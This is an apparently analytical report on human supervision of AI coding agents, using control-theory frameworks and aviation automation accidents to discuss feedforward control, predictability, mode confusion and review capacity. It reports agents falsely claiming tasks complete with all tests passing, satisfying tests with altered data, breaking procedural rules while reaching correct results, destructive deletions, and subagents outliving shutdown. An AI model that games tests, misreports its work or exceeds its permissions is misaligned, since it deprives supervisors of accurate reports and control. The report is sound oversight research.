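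ECOM shows which layers the person and the agent control during the repair, and why the agent can fill in the field correctly while serving the wrong goal, but its diagram has no time axis. The score shows that the agent found the blank total before anyone had decided how thorough the repair should be, and that the supervisor had no perception point in between. An analyst who wants to move a prompt or add a question needs to know this order. The score also separates recognising the kind of problem from choosing a goal, whereas ECOM has no layer for recognition.

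*Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024) later used the framework to compare air, sea and rail traffic. In the 2020 paper, Lundberg and Johansson said that nobody had yet validated the framework in a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it takes compared with other methods. They also expected long episodes to require software tools, which would probably apply to an agent session with hundreds of actions.

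### When one command belongs to two layers

Assigning a command to a layer takes judgement. As an object, a lever in a control room is always at level 1, but Lundberg and Johansson place it at the level of whatever it controls, so a lever that balances two goals belongs at level 4. The command that types 60 into the blank field is similarly hard to assign. It is tracking, because it carries out one step of a plan, but it also implements a targeting decision that a passing test is enough. An analyst who records only the tracking will miss the decision that mattered most. Recording both is more accurate but makes counts of activity at each layer harder to compare.

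Studies can also classify the same decision differently. Anthropic counted the choice of programming language as an execution decision. That is reasonable for a script that someone will use once, but for a payments service that a team must maintain for years, the choice affects who can work on it and would belong to monitoring or even targeting. Claude made 80% of the execution decisions, but some of these may therefore belong to ECOM's upper layers.

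The layers are functions and do not correspond to parts of the software. The same language model may revise its plan (monitoring) and request a command (tracking) in a single reply. Claude Code's plan mode is not the monitoring layer, because the agent can keep revising its plan after the supervisor has approved it and the mode has changed. Some developers build agents from two programs, a planner and an executor. If the executor finds a file missing and decides to rebuild it from the database, it is doing monitoring work, and a supervisor who reviews only the planner's output will not see that decision.

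## Feedforward control and how predictable agents are to their supervisors

A supervisor who corrects an agent only after seeing a result is using feedback control, and the correction can come too late. If an agent runs a command every 4 seconds and the supervisor needs 40 seconds to read a result and respond, the agent will run ten more commands before the correction arrives. A supervisor this slow has to rely on feedforward control, which means deciding in advance what the agent may do and preparing for what is likely to go wrong.

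Feedforward control requires the supervisor to have a model of the process, for example to know that an agent told to make a test pass may alter the data instead of the code. The supervisor also needs a forecast good enough to act on and a way to act before the event, such as withdrawing the agent's permission to write to a database.

A rough forecast can be good enough. Acting early pays if

probability of the problem × cost of the problem > cost of the precaution

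Suppose a block on database writes takes 10 minutes to set up, and a bad write would take up 5 hours of other teams' time. The block saves time on average if the chance of a bad write is above 10 ÷ 300, or about 3%. A supervisor who can say only that the chance is between 5% and 30% knows enough to set it up. The same forecast would not justify watching the whole session for two hours, which saves time on average only if the chance is above 40%.

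### Automation as a team player

Long before language models, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* that people must be able to observe automation and direct it. Observability required access to data and also displays that highlight events, help people anticipate what comes next, and make abnormal patterns visible at a glance. A raw log of an agent's tool calls contains the data but does little of this. Directability meant that people could redirect part of the automation's work without having to choose between leaving it alone and taking over completely.

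Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, set out a longer list. In their view, the members of a team of people and software agents must:

1. commit to working together and keeping a shared understanding
2. model one another's intentions and actions
3. be predictable to one another
4. accept direction
5. make their status and intentions obvious
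6. interpret the signals that others give
7. negotiate goals
8. plan collaboratively
9. help manage one another's attention
10. help keep down the cost of coordinating

They also noticed that these demands can conflict, because making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable. A coding agent that changes its approach when a test fails is more useful, but its supervisor will find it harder to predict what it will do next.

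*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a method for designing robots that work with people, focuses on observability, predictability and directability. In it, a team member is predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions when planning their own. The three properties closely match what feedforward requires. Observability helps a supervisor build a model of the agent, predictability makes a forecast possible, and directability lets the supervisor act on that forecast, though a stop button alone is little help against an event that nobody expected.

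### Five ways to act early

Supervisors of agents have several feedforward instruments, each of which depends on a different prediction:

| Instrument | What the supervisor has to predict | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written task | How the agent will interpret the request | The agent guesses wrongly about something unstated |
| Standing instruction file | What will matter in many future tasks | The agent ignores an instruction, or two instructions conflict |
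| Approved plan | Which steps will solve the problem, and in what order | The agent leaves the plan, or gets a detail of a step wrong |
| Allow and deny rules | Which actions will be safe or harmful | An allowed action does harm |
| Tests written beforehand | What a correct result will look like | A wrong result passes |

People who write tasks often leave out constraints that seem obvious to them. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) describes a "clarification spiral" in which an agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and adds a constraint, and the next attempt brings a new misunderstanding. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much clearer wording helps by rewriting the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, to state what would count as success. The share of tasks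 completed in all of three runs rose from 45% to 58% with GPT-5, but only from 36% to 38% with Kimi 2.5. The added criteria came from the program that graded the tasks. Supervisors have no such program, so they would probably gain less.

Standing instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, save supervisors from repeating themselves, because the agent's software loads them at the start of every session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to check whether 6,541 sets of changes made by agents in 268 projects complied with these files. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. The overall compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether agents will follow a particular instruction. Supervisors could review past changes to find which instructions an agent ignores, and may need to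 enforce those with software.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) reports instead that agents follow such instructions well, although the files raised costs by over 20% and generally did not help agents complete more tasks. Voria and colleagues point out that this earlier work looked at which tools agents used in controlled tasks, whereas their own study examined the changes agents made in real projects.

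An agent can also do worse because it follows an instruction. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page rules file and graded their work with hidden tests. Two of the rules conflicted. One called for idempotency keys, labels that stop a system from processing the same request twice, and the other told agents to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents kept to the task. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Dhuri had not planned the conflict and ran each combination only once, so the result shows that a reasonable-looking rules file can lower an agent's score but not how often this happens.

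Allow and deny rules can work even if the agent ignores them, because other software enforces them. Dhuri also placed a filter between three of the agents and a mock online service. The agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 task steps, and the filter blocked every attempt. But someone has to predict what to forbid, and a rule against deleting records does not stop an agent from overwriting them.

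Tests written beforehand make the supervisor's idea of a correct result concrete. According to Wang and colleagues, developers rarely write them before prompting an agent, and if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. In Dhuri's study, Codex CLI reported in 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file that the task was complete and all tests passed, while the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The agent's own tests did pass, but they checked its own interpretation of the task.

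### How closely agents follow a plan

A plan predicts the path an agent will take, but usually nothing forces the agent to take it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software faults. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, edit the code, and validate the repair. The researchers scored each run with a formula:

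compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share of planned phases that it started in sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds other kinds of activity. An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63 overall. One that completes every phase but reproduces the fault before looking for the code scores 0.75 for order and 0.91 overall.

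The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the planned sequence but added activities that weren't in the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easier faults and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. On a second, harder benchmark, compliance fell by 13% on average. Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for one model, left it about the same for the others, and helped all of them fix more faults.

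Departing from the plan sometimes helped. Every model fixed fewer faults overall without a plan, but together the models also fixed 96 that they had failed to fix with the standard plan, or 31 after excluding faults with inconsistent results. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had required a test that reproduced the fault, and the agent had written a faulty test and kept trying to satisfy it. Klein and colleagues described this conflict between adaptability and predictability. An agent that always followed the plan would have been easier to predict, but it would have kept trying to satisfy the faulty test.

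These were general plans in an agent's standing instructions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Agents might follow a plan more or less closely if a supervisor had just approved it for a specific job.

### Whether an agent succeeds twice

Predicting an agent's outcome is a separate problem from predicting its path. The agent may reach the same result by a different path each time, or follow the same path and fail at a different point. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used general research tasks and simulated customer service, running every task five times.

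For outcomes, they calculated

consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

A task that the agent always completes, or always fails, scores 1 for consistency. A task that it completes in three runs out of five scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can therefore differ widely in consistency. An agent that always completes 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that completes each task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. A supervisor can learn which 40 tasks to keep away from the first agent, but can't learn from experience when the second is about to fail.

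Outcome consistency was low across the models, including recent ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The agents took similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. A supervisor could therefore predict fairly well that an agent would search, read and edit, but less well in what order.

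The desktop tasks show a similar mixture. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report how often each agent completed a task in one run and in all of three runs. The last column cubes the first, which gives the result to expect if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent:

| Model | One run | All three runs | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 19% |
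| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 35% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The agents did much better than the figures in the last column, so their failures must have clustered on particular tasks. That helps a supervisor who knows which tasks those are. But in a test with ten runs, the GPT-5 agent completed only about 36% of tasks every time. It completed another 42% in some runs but not others. When the researchers gave three smaller models the same written plan in every run and removed the randomness from their word choice, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by at most 6 percentage points.

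Supervisors rarely give an agent the same task twice, so they have to generalise from one task to another. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that consistency on a repeated task tends to rise with accuracy, while consistency across different tasks does not. A more accurate agent may therefore be no easier to predict on a new task from its past work.

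### Who can forecast success

A supervisor can get a forecast by asking the agent for one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work produced the most realistic estimates.

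A supervisor needs an agent's probabilities to be realistic on average, and also to show which tasks it is more likely to fail. If an agent gives itself a 70% chance on each of ten tasks and completes seven, its average estimate is exactly right, but the supervisor still cannot tell which three to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become noticeably better at estimating their average success but, on the general research tasks, had not become better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

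There is less evidence about people's forecasts. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that first-time users generally did not know what to expect when they sent a prompt. Some broke a task into steps and entered only the first, which the agent treated as the whole job. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked 73 people, most of them frequent users, whether they had experienced various kinds of failure or considered them plausible. Their answers show what people expect of agents in general, but to measure a supervisor's forecasts, researchers would have to ask for a probability before each run and compare it with the result, as Kaddour and colleagues did with agents.

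### A plan followed to the letter

Suppose the supervisor of the payments repair approves this plan:

1. Run the failing test and read the refund code.
2. Change the code to add up the individual refunds.
3. Run all the refund tests.
4. Delete the 12 trial refunds that the tests leave in the staging database.

The agent carries out all four steps in order, and every test passes. But the clean-up command takes an argument that specifies whose trial records to delete, and the agent mistakenly enters "all" instead of "payments". The command deletes 3,012 records, 3,000 of which belong to other teams.

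A score like the one Liu and colleagues used would be a perfect 1, because it compares phases and ignores command details. Checking the goal at the targeting layer would not have caught the mistake either, because the goal was right. At the monitoring layer, the plan was sound, and someone checking progress might have noticed the number of deleted records, but only after the deletion. The tests ran before the deletion and covered only refunds.

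The regulating layer could have prevented the damage by setting a limit, such as letting the agent delete only the payments team's records, but the supervisor would have had to think of this while approving the plan. Otherwise, the last chance to prevent the damage was at the tracking layer, where the wrong word first appeared. A permission prompt would have shown it, although a supervisor who had just approved the plan might not have read the command closely.

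Software could also check the command's argument. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, explain that when a tool call names an operation and its arguments in a fixed format, the service that receives it can check them before acting. A format check alone would accept "all" because it is a valid value, so the service must also check what this agent is allowed to delete. A trial run could add another safeguard by counting the records without deleting them. Software could then compare that count with the plan, which mentions 12 trial refunds, and a count of 3,012 should stop the command.

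### When checking the outcome is enough

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to predict the steps an agent will take. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent should forecast only whether it will eventually succeed, because long tasks have many valid solutions, which makes the correctness of a single step poorly defined. A supervisor might likewise ignore the steps and check the result.

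This works well for the change to the refund code because the agent edits a copy, the tests show whether the repair works, and the supervisor can discard a failed attempt. The supervisor doesn't need to predict which file the agent will read first. If each attempt takes 3 minutes and has an independent 50% chance of success, a working repair takes 6 minutes on average.

Feedback control works badly for actions that nobody can reverse. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a user asks an agent to transfer 5,000 yuan to a named person, and the agent submits the transfer without confirming the account, the amount or the fee. Checking the outcome would reveal a wrong account only after the money had gone. If the account happened to be right, the check would not reveal the missing confirmation, and the agent might skip it again.

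The final state may also contain no trace of a broken rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reaches by violating mandatory constraints. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an agent using an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a perfect score for its results, and found that the agent had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). Training may contribute to these violations. In experiments described in *RLVP* (2026), agents rewarded only for results learned to solve simple tasks, but in nearly every run they broke rules, such as a requirement to check a precondition before acting. Adding a penalty for violations nearly eliminated them, and the agents still solved most of the tasks. The penalty requires rules that software can verify.

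Broader outcome checks would catch more failures, but they also need feedforward, because their authors must predict what could go wrong. Counting everyone's records before and after the payments repair would have exposed the deletion, but someone would have had to think of that check in advance. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that speeds up a product catalogue by querying the database directly, although the application's design requires all queries to go through a separate module. The code passes its tests and the pages load faster. A check would catch the violation only if somebody had put the design rule into a form that software could test.

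A supervisor can reasonably let an agent choose its own steps while it works on a disposable copy with good tests. Predicting individual commands is worth the effort when they can move money, send messages or change records that other people use.

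## Automation surprises and mode confusion on the flight deck

Airline pilots were supervising automation long before anyone used a coding agent. In the 1980s, airliners with "glass cockpits", named after the screens that replaced many of the dials, had automation that could fly most of a route. Pilots soon reported that it sometimes did things nobody in the cockpit expected.

### What each system controls

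Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path towards the runway. The autothrottle moves the throttle levers to hold a speed or a set thrust. The flight management system stores the planned route, altitudes and speeds, and sends the other two systems their targets in sequence. Pilots can program a whole route on a keyboard or set a single target, such as a heading, on a separate panel. In ECOM's terms, the autopilot and autothrottle do the tracking, the flight management system does much of the regulating, and the crew keeps most of the monitoring and targeting.

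Each system has several automation modes, which determine what it controls and how. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude with one flight management system. Short labels on the pilots' main displays show which modes are active, but pilots have to know what each mode will do next.

The same input can have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods mention an airliner on which pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent through the same display, where 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is a descent of about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend four times as fast as intended. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats such mistakes as a breakdown of the person and machine together, because they happen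 only when the user loses track of the mode and the device responds differently to the same input in each mode.

### How a mode changes without a command

Modes can change automatically when the aircraft reaches a target. For example, an aircraft that climbs to its selected altitude levels off and switches to holding that altitude.

The automation can also change modes to protect the aircraft. Suppose a pilot selects a rate of climb so high that the aircraft starts to lose speed. The automation abandons that rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe. The aircraft may then climb much more slowly without further pilot input. In ECOM's terms, the automation has changed a target at the regulating layer, but the crew may think it is still tracking the old one.

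A third kind of change follows a pilot's input but isn't what the pilot intended. Sarter and Woods give the example of a 1990 crash at Bangalore, where the pilot selected a lower altitude during the flight. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, the new selection also activated a mode called open descent, which reduced the engines to idle and held the speed by lowering the nose. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to check the mode labels.

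Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode is active. Automation surprise is a broader category, which Woods and Sarter (1998) define in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* as a situation in which the automation's action or inaction surprises the crew. A pilot can know which mode is active and still be surprised by what the automation does.

### What pilots reported

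The human factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed volunteer Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% that it had modes and features they did not understand. According to Wiener, the most common questions in these cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, how the crew had got into that mode.

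Sarter and Woods put Wiener's two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that they did not understand all its modes and features. The 19 pilots who had experience with another glass cockpit were much less likely to agree with the second statement (11%, compared with 54% of those without it).

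Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the pilots who didn't reply had ever been surprised, about 90 pilots at a single airline had been, or 10% of those who received the questionnaire.

The pilots also reported particular incidents, 28 of which involved mode changes they had not commanded. Another incident began when air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. When they then started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The aircraft had tracked its targets throughout,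 but the stored cruising altitude was out of date.

### What pilots could predict

Surveys depend on pilots noticing and remembering their surprises, so Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews during training for the 737-300 and then tested 20 pilots individually on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of the pilots had experience flying the aircraft, and six were finishing their training.

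Most pilots managed the routine tasks well, but many had trouble with unusual ones. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still advancing the levers towards take-off thrust, so it will push them forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who did mentioned it only because he thought it was standard procedure.

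Later the researchers switched off the glide slope, the radio signal that marks the path down to the runway. The glide slope indicator disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that a missing indication is a poor way to signal a fault.

These results are weak evidence of how often pilots make such mistakes on ordinary flights, because the researchers built the scenario around known problems. Each pilot also flew with an instructor who did not volunteer help, whereas a normal crew has two pilots who can correct each other. The study does show that pilots can overestimate what they know. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

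Later researchers used eye tracking to find out what pilots look at. In one experiment, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. They watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels, and often missed automatic mode changes. Another experiment also found that crews relied little on the labels. A pilot can look at a label without understanding it, so eye tracking is better evidence that a pilot missed a change than that they understood it.

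The findings fit Woods and Sarter's observation that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays of what the automation is doing. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter consider surprises most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

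### Turkish Airlines 1951

All three conditions were present on 25 February 2009, when a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam. The accident killed nine people, including the three pilots. This account follows the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet. The altimeter system treated this reading as valid, so it raised no alarm and did not switch the autothrottle to the right-hand altimeter. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right-hand autopilot, which received the correct height.

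As the aircraft began to follow the glide slope, the autothrottle entered "retard flare", a mode that reduces the engines to idle just before touchdown and normally engages only below 27 feet. Because the height reading was false and the flaps were already extended, the conditions for this mode were met hundreds of feet up. The autopilot meanwhile kept the aircraft on the glide slope by raising the nose further as the speed fell. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes the autothrottle and autopilot as diverging. Each tracked its own target correctly, but together they brought the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings no longer provide enough lift.

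The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet, and the stall warning shook the control column at 460 feet. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, the crew had roughly 25 seconds between the two events, while they were still working through the landing checklist.

The first officer responded to the warning by pushing the control column and throttle levers forward. The captain then took over, which probably interrupted this movement, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. In the aborted take-off the problem was the reverse, since the autothrottle would have pushed the levers forward. The autothrottle was then disconnected from the captain's side, but no thrust was selected at first. The levers were fully forward nine seconds after the warning began, but by then the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet of height left, too little to recover.

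In ECOM's terms, the autothrottle acted at the regulating layer when it replaced the target of 144 knots with idle thrust. The crew apparently believed it was still working only at the tracking layer, holding the speed they had selected. This is an inference from their failure to respond, since none of the pilots survived.

The captain's display showed −8 feet, the mode label read "RETARD", and the speed indicator began to flash at 126 knots, but nothing showed the crew that the autothrottle was using the false height reading to control thrust. The Board concluded that they could not have known this, because neither their manuals for use in flight nor their training explained it. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a separate study for the Board, also treats the accident as an automation surprise and examines how training can leave pilots with faulty models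 of the automation.

The Board also identified failures that did not depend on understanding the altimeter. The crew did not monitor the aircraft's speed and nose angle. They also continued the approach, although the airline's rules for poor visibility required them to abandon it if they had not finished their preparations by 1,000 feet. Following that rule would have changed the goal at the targeting layer from landing to climbing away and trying again.

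### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic trim function, called MCAS, that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on one sensor, which gave false readings, and that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction. MCAS therefore kept pushing the nose down while the crew tried to raise it. Molloy notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) that the final report lists nine contributing factors, so MCAS is only part of the explanation.

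MCAS acted at the tracking layer, because it corrected a measured angle that exceeded a fixed limit. The crew responded at the same layer by correcting each movement of the nose. But the false measurement remained, so MCAS could act on it again. The pilots could have stopped the cycle at the regulating layer by switching off the electric trim motor, which MCAS used to move the tail.

It is less clear at which layer the crew believed the machine was acting. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators as saying that the crew did not understand the interactions or know how to resolve them. They may have seen a series of separate disturbances without knowing that a single function was causing them. If so, this was an automation surprise but not mode confusion in the usual sense of being wrong about the mode, because the crew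 had no mode in mind. They lacked feedback about what was moving the trim and which measurement had triggered it.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. Albright, a pilot who wrote a case study of the accident, writes that Boeing expected them to treat a malfunction like a trim fault they already knew. To do that, the crew had to recognise the fault while correcting each new push of the nose. AirlineRatings also reports that Boeing had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator. A test with a single activation could have shown that pilots could correct it, but not whether they would recognise the pattern of repeated activations.

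### Do the layers explain more than a poor display?

A simpler explanation of both accidents is poor displays. On the Turkish aircraft, for instance, a larger or flashing "RETARD" label would help a crew that had not noticed it. But the label also appears during every normal landing with the autothrottle on, so a pilot must connect it with the aircraft's height to recognise it as a warning.

The layered reading highlights that connection and suggests other remedies. The autothrottle could compare both altimeters before changing its target, or show the crew which height reading had triggered the change. In the Lion Air case, the layered reading suggests showing the crew what is moving the trim, because a clearer indication of the nose's position would only help them correct each movement.

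Sarter and Woods's simulator study also shows that displays are not the only problem. Sixteen pilots forgot to mention disconnecting the autothrottle when they answered a question before take-off, so no display had misled them. ECOM's layers are convenient for locating a missing connection, but other methods can find it too. Sarter and Woods reached their conclusions about feedback and gaps in pilots' knowledge without using ECOM.

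The layered model also cannot show which failure mattered most. A valid height reading, attention to airspeed, an abandoned approach or a quicker recovery might each have prevented the Turkish Airlines crash. Similar connections between layers may be missing on thousands of flights that land safely. Woods and Sarter also warn that the evidence looks much clearer afterwards than it did to the crew.

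Even the choice of layer is open to dispute. Describing "retard flare" as regulating is more useful here than describing it as tracking, because it explains why the crew's speed target stopped having any effect. But this is the analyst's interpretation, and the flight data could not prove it wrong. One could argue that "retard flare" is also tracking, since the autothrottle was only applying a rule that engineers had written.

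### Mode confusion with AI agents

AI agents have permission modes, which can also change or stop matching what a supervisor believes. The left column of this table gives features that Anthropic documents for Claude Code. The right column is conjecture about how each could confuse a supervisor:

| What the software can do | How a supervisor could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Return from auto mode to manual approval after repeated blocks | Leave the agent to work overnight and find it waiting at a prompt |
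| Remember an approval for later actions of the same kind | Forget the approval and expect a prompt that never appears |
| Give a subagent different tools and permissions from the main agent | Assume that a restriction on one also applies to the other |
| Summarise a long conversation, which may lose early instructions | Rely on a limit that is no longer in the agent's context |

The documentation shows that these mismatches can happen, but not how often they happen or how much harm they do. Researchers could measure this by adapting the method of Sarter and Woods, who questioned pilots during quiet phases of the flight without interrupting the simulation. At similar moments, researchers could ask supervisors what the agent may do next without approval.

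With the forgotten approval, as with the lost glide slope signal, people have to notice that something is missing. A supervisor might approve all database commands on Monday while repairing a disposable copy. On Thursday, the same project connects to a shared database. The supervisor expects a prompt before anything changes and takes its absence to mean that the agent is still reading files. If the agent is actually deleting records, the supervisor may find out only from the result, as pilots often did.

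A lost instruction could be harder to detect. If a supervisor writes "don't change the shared database" at the start of a session and a later summary omits it, the permission mode stays the same and its label is still correct. This would be an automation surprise without a mode change. A deny rule would still apply, because it does not depend on the agent's context.

One remedy is to ask for consent to every mode change. Sarter and Woods considered a stricter version for cockpits, in which every team member, human or machine, would have to agree to each input. They thought this could help people keep track of the automation, but objected that checking everything would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. Asking only when a change gives an agent more freedom would interrupt supervisors less. They would still need a notice when a change reduces the agent's freedom, so that they do not come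 back to an unfinished job.

A supervisor who knows an AI agent's mode can predict much less about what it will do next than a pilot who knows an autopilot's mode. Engineers can list an autopilot's modes and the conditions for moving between them. A pilot who knew that the autothrottle would go to idle at a reading below 27 feet with the flaps extended could have predicted the effect of a −8-foot reading. Claude Code's permission modes can also be listed, but they determine only which actions need approval. Two agents in the same permission mode can pursue different subgoals, and one agent can change its approach without changing mode.

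Supervisors do have one advantage over pilots, because they can ask the agent Wiener's three questions and get answers in words. Those answers may be wrong, especially about the future, since agents can greatly overestimate their chances of success. The log is more reliable for the first question because it records which commands the agent ran. Supervisors can also use it to answer Sarter and Woods's fourth question if the software records every change of permission mode and its cause.

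## When the agent's loop runs faster than the supervisor's

A supervisor can read a log to see what an agent has just done, but if the agent keeps working, the log will have grown before they finish reading. To control a single action, the supervisor has to evaluate, choose and act within the time available. Controlling a stream of actions also requires doing this often enough to keep up, and each action the supervisor misses can change the situation they are evaluating.

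### How many actions a supervisor can review

If an agent does not wait for approval, the share of its actions that a supervisor can review depends on how fast they arrive and how long each review takes:

share reviewed = 1 ÷ (actions per minute × minutes per review)

Suppose an agent runs a command every 4 seconds, or 15 a minute, and each review takes 40 seconds. The supervisor can review 10% of the commands. With 20 such agents, the share falls to 0.5%. The formula assumes that the supervisor does nothing else and never slows down, so the real share would be lower. (A result above 1 means that the supervisor can review everything.)

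A supervisor who reviews a random tenth of the commands has a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular mistake. A supervisor who reads every command in order falls further and further behind. After ten minutes, they have just finished reading the 15th command, which ran nine minutes earlier.

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's plan, goals, current state and earlier actions. Reading faster therefore helps only up to a point, and a short command can take as long to review as a long one.

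### How much happens before an intervention takes effect

A supervisor who spots a problem still needs time to respond:

further actions = action rate × (time to notice + time to judge + time to stop)

If a supervisor takes two minutes to notice a problem, one to judge it and one to stop the agent, an agent running 15 commands a minute will run 60 more in that time. An agent twice as fast would run 120. This estimate assumes a steady rate and counts every command equally, although many only read files. If one command in 20 changes something outside the project, the 60 would include three such changes.

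The time to stop an agent may also be longer than it looks, because the delay lasts until its last subagent stops. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, that subagents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that launched them.

### How many agents one person can supervise

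Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working well again:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

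If an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention (the interaction time), one person can supervise five agents, because the other four keep working while the person attends to one. Cummings and Mitchell later added to the interaction time the time that machines spend waiting for an operator who is busy or hasn't noticed that they need attention. With 3 minutes of waiting, the number of agents one person can supervise (the fan-out) drops to three.

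Faster agents reduce the fan-out. If a new model did the same 12 minutes of work in 3, one person could supervise only two agents instead of five. The two would finish no more jobs than the five did, because each job still takes 3 minutes of the supervisor's attention, which limits the total to 20 an hour. If the supervisor kept all five agents open, each would work for 3 minutes in every 15 and spend the other 12 waiting for a person.

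*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar figure from Anthropic, whose Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This could be because supervisors are overloaded, or because people leave sessions open while they are away.

Fan-out assumes that the agents are alike, work independently and need attention at different times. It also assumes that the supervisor can repair whatever went wrong by interacting with the agent. That assumption suits a robot that drifts off course better than an agent that can delete a database with one command. An agent's neglect time is hard to estimate because the agent may go wrong after a minute and still appear to be making progress.

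### Which layers the supervisor loses first

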